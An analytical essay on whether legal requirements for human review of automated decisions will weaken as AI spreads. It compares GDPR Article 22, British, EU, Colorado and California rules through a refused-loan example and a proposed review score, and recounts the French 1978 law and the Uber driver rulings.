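# Will legal demands for human review of automated decisions weaken as AI becomes familiar?

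## What the law asks for when it asks for a human

Human review requirements are legal rules that a person must make, approve, oversee or be able to reconsider certain decisions produced by a machine. They exist in data protection, consumer credit, medicine, insurance and employment law, and newer AI statutes contain more of them. These requirements may plausibly weaken as people grow used to AI and as AI makes fewer mistakes. That forecast is hard to assess in the abstract because the rules all require a human but give the affected person very different things.

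### One refused loan under five kinds of rule

Suppose a woman applies online for an £8,000 loan and the lender's software refuses her within seconds. Her credit file contains a default by a previous tenant at her address. Nobody at the lender has looked at the file, and she does not yet know about the default.

One kind of rule bans solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person with no meaningful human involvement. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose recitals cite the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a typical case. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018), which set out European regulators' common reading, treat the article as a general prohibition that protects people whether or not they invoke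 it. Software may still decide alone where a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on contract or consent must still offer the applicant human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest the refusal. The Working Party reads "necessary" narrowly, so a lender fails the test if a less intrusive method would work as well, but it accepts that sheer volume can make routine human involvement impractical. In practice, the lender therefore has some say in whether a person makes the decision before the applicant hears it or gets involved only if she asks afterwards.

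Prior approval removes that choice, because a person must agree before the decision takes effect. A loan officer would have to confirm a refusal before the lender sent it, whatever the applicant had consented to. The clearest current example is in the AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match from certain biometric identification systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this rule does not apply to police, migration and border uses where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

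Under review on request, the refusal stands and the applicant may ask a person to reconsider it. Britain adopted this model for most decisions in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The lender must give her information about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks for it, and let her contest the result. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives the example of a loan applicant who might need to know what data the lender processed, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). With that information she has a fair chance of spotting the stray default. The lender has a month to respond, and can take two more months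 if the request is complex.

EU credit law contains a similar right with a wider trigger. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding a human step at the end. Applicants can obtain an explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive replaced its predecessor on 20 November 2026, following the timetable in Bandini's *European Union* (2023), written for the Library of Congress. It binds lenders only through national law, and some countries are late in updating theirs. Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported on 2 October that Brussels had given Spain two months to bring its rules into line.

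Colorado has a looser law. The governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *User/subject right in bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Like the EU directive, it applies even where software only influences the outcome, and it covers lending. But lenders owe refused applicants an opportunity for human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so they could argue that reviewing small loans costs too much.

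A duty to keep a trained overseer applies to the system and gives the applicant no individual right. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, watch for anomalies, and override or stop them. Those people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An overseer at the lender might monitor refusal rates across ten thousand applications without ever reading the applicant's. Lenders do not have this duty yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses whose rules the EU postponed in July 2026, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

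The last kind of rule requires an explanation but no human involvement. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns her down to send a notice that gives its specific reasons or offers to supply them. Colorado lets lenders use the same notice to meet the state's own disclosure duty if it contains enough information. The reasons might lead her to the stray default, and she could then dispute the entry and apply again, but the Act doesn't require anyone at the lender to reconsider the decision.

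### When a person's part is meaningful

Most of these rules achieve little if a signature is enough to satisfy them. The Working Party therefore asked for oversight that is more than a "token gesture", by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who should consider all the relevant data. It also said that a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

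Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can also declare, by regulations that Parliament must approve, that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to lower the standard without passing a new Act.

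For now the detail comes from the regulator. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria for the reviewer. The person should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the decision. They should do this in every case, before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, so spot checks do not qualify. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" overlaps with this list but is stricter in two ways, because the reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output.

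None of these definitions specifies how long a review should take. Crick (2026) comes closer in *Human rights in the loop*. Commenting on a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, he or she argues that reviewers need real permission and practical power to act on their own judgement within the time available. Time belongs in the definition because an employer can cut reviewers' time without changing any rule. Meaningful human involvement is therefore best understood as review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome.

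A clerk at the lender who sees only the applicant's name and a low score has no way to notice that the default belongs to someone else, even with full authority to approve the loan. The clerk fails the European, British and Colorado tests, and under the GDPR the refusal remains solely automated even though the clerk signed it. Access to the file would change the answer. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager who reviews attendance data before issuing a warning for lateness is meaningfully involved, although an automated clocking-in system collected the data and flagged the employee. A clerk who could open the file with one click but almost never does also passes on paper. Only records of what reviewers look at, or the override rate (the share of machine outputs that reviewers change), would reveal the problem.

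A doctor who reads a scan before seeing the AI's reading is in a much better position, because the doctor has the primary evidence and has formed a view that the software could not have influenced. Whether the doctor's involvement is meaningful still depends on who makes the final decision. If the doctor goes on to compare the two readings and settle the diagnosis, it plainly is. But if the hospital's software takes the doctor's finding as one input among several and decides by itself whether to recall the patient, the doctor has reviewed nothing. The ICO says that a decision stays within the rules on automated decisions where a human only supplies the data, and the same reasoning would probably apply here.

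### Four reasons for requiring a person

Scholars have proposed many roles for the human in automated decisions. Crick cites a 2023 article by Crootof and colleagues that lists correcting errors, justifying decisions and bearing accountability, among others. Four reasons for requiring a person matter most for forecasting, and greater machine accuracy does not affect them equally.

Catching errors is the most vulnerable of these purposes. If software errs less than the people checking it, a reviewer who overrides it may do more harm than good. But a reviewer who is worse on average can still help by making different mistakes from the machine's and recognising when to step in. In the loan case, a reviewer who phoned the applicant might have discovered the stray default. Still, the error-catching argument already had some weaknesses. In 2022 Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight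 of government algorithms and argued, in Crick's summary, that they often assume abilities people do not reliably have.

Respect for the person is a different kind of reason to require human review. On this view, someone facing a serious decision deserves the attention of another human being, even if a machine would make no errors. But the argument might lose political force if people stop minding that machines make these decisions. If loan applicants come to prefer an answer in seconds to an interview with a loan officer, few of them will ask a legislator to protect the interview.

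The need to hold someone responsible also survives, since someone must answer for even rare errors. Crick cites Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition that a system's behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. It is less clear that this requires a reviewer in each case. A legislature could make the lender liable for every wrongful refusal and let the lender decide whether reviewers are worth paying for. The law would then no longer require human review, even though the need to hold someone responsible remained.

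The ability to contest a decision seems the most durable of the four. Even if only 1% of a million refusals are wrong, that is 10,000 wrong refusals, and the person refused often knows the fact that would correct the mistake. But contesting a decision requires review only on request, and a second machine might hear the appeal. Accuracy alone is not a reason to rule that out, so the case for a human appeal has to rest on respect or responsibility.

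Better machines therefore threaten prior approval considerably more than review on request. If capability drives the law, requirements should tend to shift from prior approval to review on request, and total repeal should be less common. Britain's reform fits this pattern, though that alone does not establish that improving accuracy caused it. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

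### The forecast as a chain of premises

Familiarity is supposed to work by another route, through public opinion, and the route has several steps:

1. AI becomes familiar.
2. People then worry less about machines making decisions.
3. Legislators feel less pressure to insist on a human.
4. Human review requirements weaken.
5. This happens while automated systems take on larger decisions.

Familiarity here means experience with a particular kind of automated system, which general use of AI may not provide. Someone can use a chatbot every day and never learn that software refused their loan. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making, rising to 10% among large firms, according to the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Use is more common in finance, where 75% of firms used AI and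 55% of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making, though very few were fully autonomous. Many people have probably been exposed to more automated decisions than they realise, and exposure they don't notice is unlikely to reassure them.

Experience might also leave people as worried as before, or more worried, if they learn about these systems mainly through their failures. The same ICO document cites a government survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human involvement, but one survey cannot show whether worry falls as use grows. The premise would be supported if worry declined among the people with the most experience, though no change over years of rising use would count heavily against it.

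The link between public worry and legislation looks weaker. Parliament loosened the British rule in 2025, when nine in ten adults had recently expressed concern, so legislators were evidently responding to something else. They may have been responding to business costs, since the ICO cites a survey in which 34% of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI. Pressure for stricter rules need not come from the general public either. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September 2026, although Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the government made no commitments by the deadline for its response.

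Legal requirements for human review may remain even if public pressure for them fades, because repealing a statute takes effort and public indifference gives no one a reason to make that effort. The requirements could still weaken in practice, with no change to the law, if reviewers spend less time on each case and stop changing results.

Most of the alarm depends on the last premise, which fails if legislators sort decisions by their stakes. They could drop review for small overdrafts and keep it for mortgages, dismissals and surgery. There is some sign of this already. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and according to the ICO, firms classed 62% of the automated uses in UK finance as low in materiality. If review weakened only for low-stakes decisions, the change would matter much less than the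 forecast suggests.

A chain like this is less probable than it feels, because all five premises must hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that requirements weaken at all could be much higher, because they can weaken for reasons unrelated to familiarity, as the British case suggests. Whether the rules will weaken and whether familiarity will be the cause therefore need separate probabilities.

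## Deciding what counts as a weaker requirement

"Will human oversight erode?" is too vague to have a right or wrong answer because it doesn't specify a law, a date or an amount. "Oversight" could mean a right in a statute, a regulator's guidance or the minutes a recruiter spends on a file, and one of these can get stronger while another gets weaker. Without a threshold for "erode", a forecaster could defend a yes with any discouraging headline or a no with any clause that survived.

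In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a shorter one. The law firm Davis Polk called the new framework "decidedly narrower", while PYMNTS headlined its article *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Both readings are defensible as descriptions of the whole act, but neither shows whether a refused applicant now has a stronger or weaker claim to human review than before.

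### The review score

The review score splits a human review requirement into five parts and gives each 0, 1 or 2 points, for a total between 0 and 10. No court or regulator uses this home-made measure, and its only purpose is to make forecasts checkable.

| Part | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One narrow kind of decision, or exceptions that remove most cases | Several serious kinds of decision, but with whole sectors exempt or a condition that lets organisations refuse | Nearly all serious decisions about people |
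| Trigger | Any human step, even a token one, takes the decision outside the rule | The rule applies unless a person was meaningfully involved | The rule applies whenever the machine's output influenced the decision |
| Timing | No guaranteed human look at the individual case | Review on request, after the decision takes effect | Prior approval |
| Quality | No standard for what the reviewer does | The reviewer must have authority or information, but not both | The reviewer must have both, and must not simply accept the output |
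| Enforcement | Nobody can penalise a breach | A public authority can, but the person affected cannot sue | A public authority can, and the person affected can sue |

A law with no human review requirement, such as one that only makes lenders give reasons, scores 0 overall. Scorers should use the wording of statutes, regulations and binding court rulings as of a stated date, and leave out non-binding guidance. Where a law gives organisations a choice, scorers should score the less demanding option, because many organisations will take it.

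The top mark for quality does not require a set review time. None of the legal definitions specifies one, so requiring it would give every statute the same middling mark. Cuts in reviewers' time usually count as weakening in practice.

Some points matter more than others, so a law that scores 6 is not twice as good as one that scores 3. A law with no enforcement could score 8 and protect nobody. The score is more useful for comparing a law with its earlier version than for ranking countries. It also allows questions with definite answers, such as "Will Colorado's review score be lower on 31 December 2030 than on 1 January 2027?"

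### Colorado's two acts

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was mainly an anti-discrimination law. Organisations that used "high-risk" AI had to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management programme and complete yearly impact assessments. Human review appeared only in part of one clause, which let people appeal adverse decisions and required the appeal to allow for human review "if technically feasible". The right to appeal did not apply when an appeal was against the person's interest, for instance because delay might endanger their life.

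The act's trigger earns 2 points. The act applied where AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which it defined loosely as AI output that assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. Timing earns 1 because review came on request. Quality earns 0 because the act never described human review, so a clerk who glanced at the screen and clicked to confirm would arguably have complied. Coverage earns 1. The act reached lending, jobs, housing, health care, insurance and more, but it deemed insurers compliant if they were under a separate state rule, and banks if their examiners already applied equivalent guidance on AI. Enforcement earns 1 because only the state's Attorney General could enforce the act. The total is 5.

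The 2026 replacement dropped the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, which is why lawyers called it narrower. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, lists "meaningful human review and reconsideration" among the rights it gives consumers. This time the Colorado General Assembly defined the term. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. These requirements add to the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the system, so the quality score rises from 0 to 2.

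Coverage stays at 1, although the fields and firms covered have changed. According to Mondaq, the conditional exemptions for some federally regulated firms are gone, so a bank can no longer use its examiners' guidance to qualify for one. Legal services are no longer covered. Health care still is, but the act exempts hospitals, doctors and health plans that fall under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, for nearly everything except their decisions as employers. Someone who cares mostly about medicine could reasonably call this a large reduction in coverage.

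The trigger's score also stays at 2. The new phrase is "materially influence", which means that the output was a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affected the outcome. Enforcement remains with the Attorney General alone, which scores 1 point. Until 2030, a firm generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty, if the Attorney General thinks a cure is possible. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the Department of Law in the first year.

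The replacement therefore scores 7, compared with 5 for the original. Although the act shrank, its human review requirement is stronger as written, entirely because it now defines what a reviewer must do.

### How far "commercially reasonable" reaches

The "commercially reasonable" condition weighs against that gain because it depends on cost. The condition it replaced, technical feasibility, excused very little, since a lender can nearly always find a person to read a file.

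Suppose a proper review takes a loan officer an hour and costs the lender $50. That is clearly reasonable for a $400,000 mortgage, but it is more than the lender would earn on a $500 loan that brings in $40. The condition probably has the most effect on small, numerous decisions, which firms are also most likely to automate.

Better AI could widen this gap without any change in the law's text or in public opinion. If software makes every other step of lending cheaper, an hour of a person's time becomes a larger share of the cost of a loan. This is the most direct way more capable AI could reduce human review under Colorado's law.

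The act does not define "commercially reasonable". The Attorney General's rules seem to offer some guidance, since the URL of a law-firm article about them contains the words "commercial reasonableness roadmap". That guidance could make the condition stricter or looser than the act's wording suggests.

The condition applies only to human review. The accompanying right to correct inaccurate personal data has no commercial limit. An applicant refused because of a previous tenant's default could therefore insist on correcting the entry even if the lender declined to have anyone look at her case. The lender could then run the software again and approve her without a person reading the file. She would have contested the decision successfully, but anyone who values human review as a form of respect would still find the process lacking.

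Two careful scorers could disagree about whether the condition leaves a modest gap in coverage, which would keep the mark at 1, or will remove most cases, which would lower it to 0. They could also disagree about quality if one thinks a definition must require adequate time to earn full marks. Taking the harsher view on both points lowers the 2026 act's score to 5, the same as its predecessor's. Even a pessimistic scorer would therefore find only weak evidence on this scale of a retreat from human review. If only one of two scorers sees a change, they should record it as disputed.

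### The Attorney General's rules

The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, though they were not yet final in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a candidate, and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output influenced the decision.

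An employer needs evidence to rebut the presumption. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but records of the review would probably rebut it. A manager who simply picks whoever the software ranked first, and checks nothing more, cannot rebut it.

Under Colorado law, evidence that a person really decided includes an independent look at substantial other information, the expertise and authority to conduct it, and "the time reasonably necessary". An employer can also cite decisions that went against the software's output, so an employer whose recruiters have never overridden the software will have more trouble showing that they made the decisions themselves.

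If an employer proves that a person really made the decision, the act no longer covers the tool, and the rejected candidate has no right under it to a review. This design is coherent, though it looks odd, because a person with time and authority must have a real say either before the decision or after it. The rules also strengthen the review that follows a request. The employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist", so the review is unlikely to get cheaper as the software improves.

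None of this changes Colorado's score, because trigger and quality were already at 2, the maximum. A three-point scale cannot show a strong rule becoming stronger, or later losing some of that extra strength, so scorers should note such changes beside the number.

### The lawsuit

Colorado may not enforce any of this for a while. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over the 2024 act in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement while the case continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Mills and Staney both treat the block as applying to the act's replacement too, and Staney says it ends two weeks after the judge rules.

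The older act may technically have been law for six months without anyone being able to enforce it, because its start date was 30 June 2026 and the replacement repeals it only from 1 January 2027. "Never implemented", the description Zweifel-Keegan (2026) uses in *A view from DC*, is therefore safer than the usual "never took effect".

A temporary block does not change the review score, because it leaves the law's text and the Attorney General's powers unchanged. The score would fall to 0 if a final ruling struck down the human review requirement or a federal law overrode it. Unless one of these happens, Colorado scores 7, with a note that enforcement is on hold, since the score alone does not show what protection Coloradans have today.

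### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's regulations on automated decisions, made under the state's consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They require businesses to offer people either a way to opt out of the automated process or an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

Opting out and appealing are quite different for the consumer. A person who opts out does so before the decision and gets some other process from the start, but she has to anticipate trouble. The loan applicant with the stray default did not know about it and would have had little reason to opt out. An appeal comes after the decision, when the consumer knows something went wrong.

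Businesses may well prefer appeals to opt-outs because fewer people will appeal. If 5% of a lender's 10,000 applicants opted out, it would have to handle 500 applications another way. If its software refused 3,000 applicants and 5% of those appealed, staff would reopen 150 applications. These figures are invented, but appeals come only from people who were refused, so there should usually be fewer of them than opt-outs. Scoring the less demanding option gives California 1 point for timing.

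The trigger also scores 1. The regulations apply where technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan lists three conditions for involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If a manager meets all three, the regulations don't apply to the system. In Colorado, the law would apply to the same system by default, and the manager would have to prove that it shouldn't. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained about this difference, calling Colorado's trigger a "significantly lower threshold" than California's.

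The regulations score 1 for coverage. They apply to lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but only for businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. They also exempt tools that a business uses solely to judge whether applicants can do a job or a course, provided the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. That exemption could exclude a good deal of hiring software.

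Quality is harder to score. The appeal reviewer must have authority, which supports a 1. The three conditions for human involvement could support a 2 if they also governed the appeal, but that is risky to assume because they determine whether the regulations apply. Enforcement scores 1 because public authorities enforce the privacy law and consumers can sue under it only over certain data breaches.

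| Part | Colorado 2024 | Colorado 2026 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Timing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Enforcement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **7** | **5** |

California and Colorado's old act both score 5, but for different reasons. The old act covered nearly any use of AI but required almost nothing of the reviewer, while California covers fewer systems and requires more of the reviewer. Forecasters should therefore predict the parts of the score as well as the total, because one bill could narrow a trigger and improve a definition without changing the total. California's employment law, SB 947, needs its own score.

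### Errors that produce false weakenings

Colorado's score rose by 2 points and includes no defeats for human review, although someone carelessly counting headlines over about two years would find four: a delay, a bill to restrict appeals, a court order and a repeal.

Colorado delayed the start of its 2024 act from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A postponement deprives people of a right for a time but leaves the right itself unchanged. The EU's decision to put off its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 is also a postponement. Postponements are worth recording separately, because a legislature that repeatedly delays a rule may be on its way to dropping it, and Colorado did replace its act soon after delaying it. But counting both the delay and the later repeal would count the same retreat twice.

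The bill headed *A Bill for an Act* would have removed the right of appeal for several kinds of decision, including "time-limited" ones, but neither the 2024 act as passed nor the 2026 replacement contains that restriction. It makes sense to record proposals as evidence of pressure, including pressure in the other direction. In October 2026 the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations urged Colorado to strengthen its rules.

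Changed definitions cause the reverse mistake, because a law can weaken while the wording of its main right stays the same. Colorado came close to an example in August 2026, when the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comment on what "materially influence" should mean. The draft rules offered two standards. AFSA (2026), a consumer-lending trade group, described Standard 1 as excluding an output from the act only if it was a trifling or incidental factor, so an output could be covered even when other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output could fall outside the act whenever independent factors played a significantly larger role. AFSA asked for Standard 2. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, said Standard 2 would make it easier for firms to argue that the act didn't cover a tool.

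If a lender weighs an AI score alongside verified income and existing debts, that choice could determine whether refused applicants have any right to human review. The statute's wording would be the same either way, so a scorer who looked only at the section headed "human review" would miss the difference.

Scorers need to check whether an edit to a definition changes which decisions it covers, because not every edit does. An early draft of California's regulations included the example of a manager using a spreadsheet to decide whom to promote. The final text omits that example, but according to the National Law Review, the final definition still covers spreadsheets that replace human decision-making, so the deletion may not have changed which decisions are covered.

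The last error is to confuse law with practice. Colorado's Attorney General has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. The objection is fair, because businesses need to plan, and the score should stay the same for the same reason: the promise is not binding. If Colorado does ignore most breaches, the requirement will have weakened in practice, and enforcement records will show it. From January 2028 the Attorney General must report each year on the actions filed and the cure periods offered.

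The opposite confusion is also possible. Staney worries that employers bought these tools so recruiters could get through candidates faster, and that hiring teams have never recorded how anyone reached a decision. If that is typical, Colorado could keep its 7 for years while recruiters continue to approve ranked lists in seconds.

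## Recording the European rule from 1978 to the Uber fine

Europe's rule against solely automated decisions has a much longer record than Colorado's rules, which are too new to show what happens to a human review requirement once automation becomes routine. The European rule began in a French law of 1978, reached the rest of the EU through Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, and is now Article 22 of the GDPR.

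### The French law of 1978

The French rule grew out of a scandal about government files. In the early 1970s officials planned SAFARI, a system that would have given each person one identifier across all public files. In March 1974 *Le Monde* linked the name to a hunt for the French, as Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté*, and the government set up a commission to propose safeguards.

The report of that body, the Commission Informatique et libertés (1975), prepared the ground for the law. The commission looked for existing harm and found little. It wrote that people feared computers more for what they might do than for what they did. But public bodies had more than doubled their number of computers between 1970 and 1974, and the commission preferred to act early.

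Besides errors, the commission worried about computers' reputation for accuracy. It accepted that a computer almost never miscalculates, but a result built on bad data or faulty reasoning would still carry authority, and whoever had used the computer would usually have an interest in invoking it. One of its examples was a business owner refused credit by a program he didn't know, on data he couldn't check. The commission was content for software to inform a decision if a person really exercised judgement before making it. It said that leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to a computer would be a "démission", an abdication.

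Researchers would now call much of this automation bias. Better software may not fix it, because the more often a machine is right, the harder it is for an official to justify disagreeing with it.

Parliament turned the concern into two short articles. The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from using an automated profile as a basis for any decision that appraised a person's conduct. Public bodies and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for such a decision. Neither ban had an exception for contracts or consent. Article 3 let people find out and contest the information and reasoning behind any automated result used against them. The law gave no right to have a person reconsider the case, presumably because a person should already have judged it.

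The ban applied only to appraisals of conduct that relied on a profile, so it left much automation unaffected. The commission had regarded payroll, for instance, as largely harmless because payroll applies precise rules to objective data.

The law gave modest enforcement powers to a new regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), which could inspect systems, issue warnings and report offences to prosecutors. The article of the law that lists these powers does not mention fines. The law came fully into force only on 1 January 1980, according to CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978 1980* (2023 online copy).

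### Article 15 of the 1995 directive

Few countries followed France at first. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, cites only Portugal's law of 1991 and Spain's of 1992 as examples from before the directive.

The European Commission explained in its 1990 draft that it wanted people to keep some influence over important decisions about them. It warned against judging someone solely by a "data shadow", the image of a person left in files. In its 1992 draft, it added that the output of sophisticated software looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, a concern very close to the French worry of 1975.

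According to the examples that came with the 1992 draft, an employer should not reject a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test. A lender could approve loans on a score alone, but an applicant with a bad score needed some protection, such as delaying the answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

The final directive required less. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision if it had legal or other significant effects, was based solely on automated processing, and used processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The rule therefore covered a bank that refused credit after an automated analysis of a customer's payment history, but not a cash machine that turned away an overdrawn customer. Bygrave found it unclear whether the rule covered a pension decision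 based only on income and assets, though there were solid grounds for including it.

The rule had two main exceptions. Software could decide about a contract if the person got what they had asked for, or if the organisation provided suitable safeguards, such as a chance to put their point of view. A national law could also authorise automated decisions if it contained safeguards.

People who used the right gained little. They could ask for the logic behind the decision. Bygrave argued that if they objected successfully, the organisation had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them. Countries could also choose how the right worked. Belgium banned such decisions, while Norway allowed them unless the person objected.

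Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards, because it collapsed if any one condition failed. FIDIS, an EU research network on identity, looked for case law on Article 15 and found none. The EU did not press the rule on its partners either, leaving it out of the 2000 safe harbour agreement that governed transfers of personal data to the United States.

Article 15 seems to have had little effect, but the lack of cases is only weak evidence that judges and regulators were indifferent. In 2000 Bygrave also thought that fully automated decisions of this kind were still far from widespread, and courts have few chances to apply a rule against a practice that hardly exists.

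### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, argued that Article 22 protects people better than Article 15 did, at least on its face.

Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling appears only as an example of such processing. On a plain reading, the right therefore no longer depends on the software evaluating anyone's character, and it covers the pension decision that Bygrave found difficult.

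Paragraph 2 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The consent exception is new, and the contract exception is stricter than the directive's, which did not require the automated decision to be necessary and required no safeguards when the person got what they wanted.

Paragraph 3 gives people the right to human intervention on request when a decision is based on contract or consent, a right neither earlier version had stated explicitly. But paragraph 3 does not apply where a law authorises the decision. There, paragraph 2 requires only "suitable measures", and human intervention is mentioned in the GDPR's non-binding recitals. A national parliament that wanted fewer reviewers could therefore try to authorise automated decisions one sector at a time, without any amendment to Article 22.

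Paragraph 4 restricts decisions based on sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin or religion. Even if one of the exceptions applies, the organisation needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether paragraph 1 bans these decisions or only lets people refuse them. The second reading fits the word "right" and the paragraph's place in the chapter on individuals' rights, beside the right to object, which people have to exercise. But if organisations could automate decisions until somebody complained, they would seldom need the exception for explicit consent. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party read the paragraph as a ban, and the EU's Court of Justice did the same in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

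The difference between a ban and a right that people must invoke matters most to those who have never heard of the rule. In a regulator's survey cited in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to intervene. A right they don't know to invoke does nothing for them, whereas a ban obliges the company to act before anyone complains. The European Commission has proposed rewriting the article as a set of conditions under which automation is allowed, so the argument may not be over.

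### The Amsterdam rulings

Ride-hailing drivers brought some of the cases that gave Article 22 practical force. On 14 April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers its software had dismissed (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). This was a default judgment, so the court had not tested Uber's account.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal provided a better test on 4 April 2023, when it ruled in three cases against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) summarises one case, in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without any personal contact, and the drivers lost significant income. In another, according to WageIndicator's companion summary, drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and averaged their ratings. In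 the third, according to WageIndicator's summary of that case, Ola drivers asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile".

Uber argued that its process had a human in the loop. The court found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in a database kept by the EU's agency for working conditions. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal commentary on all three rulings, reports that the court largely granted the drivers' requests.

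The drivers' case is the most useful precedent for anyone worried that reviewers will simply approve whatever the software decides, because a court examined what the reviewers had done. But the drivers had asked for information. Learning why the software suspected fraud helps a driver challenge the decision, but the driver still has to find someone willing to reconsider it.

Getting the information took further litigation. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

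### The fine of €824,990,000

The largest fine involving Article 22, imposed on Uber, began with complaints from 171 French drivers. A human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took their case to the French regulator in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The AP announced the fine on 21 August 2026.

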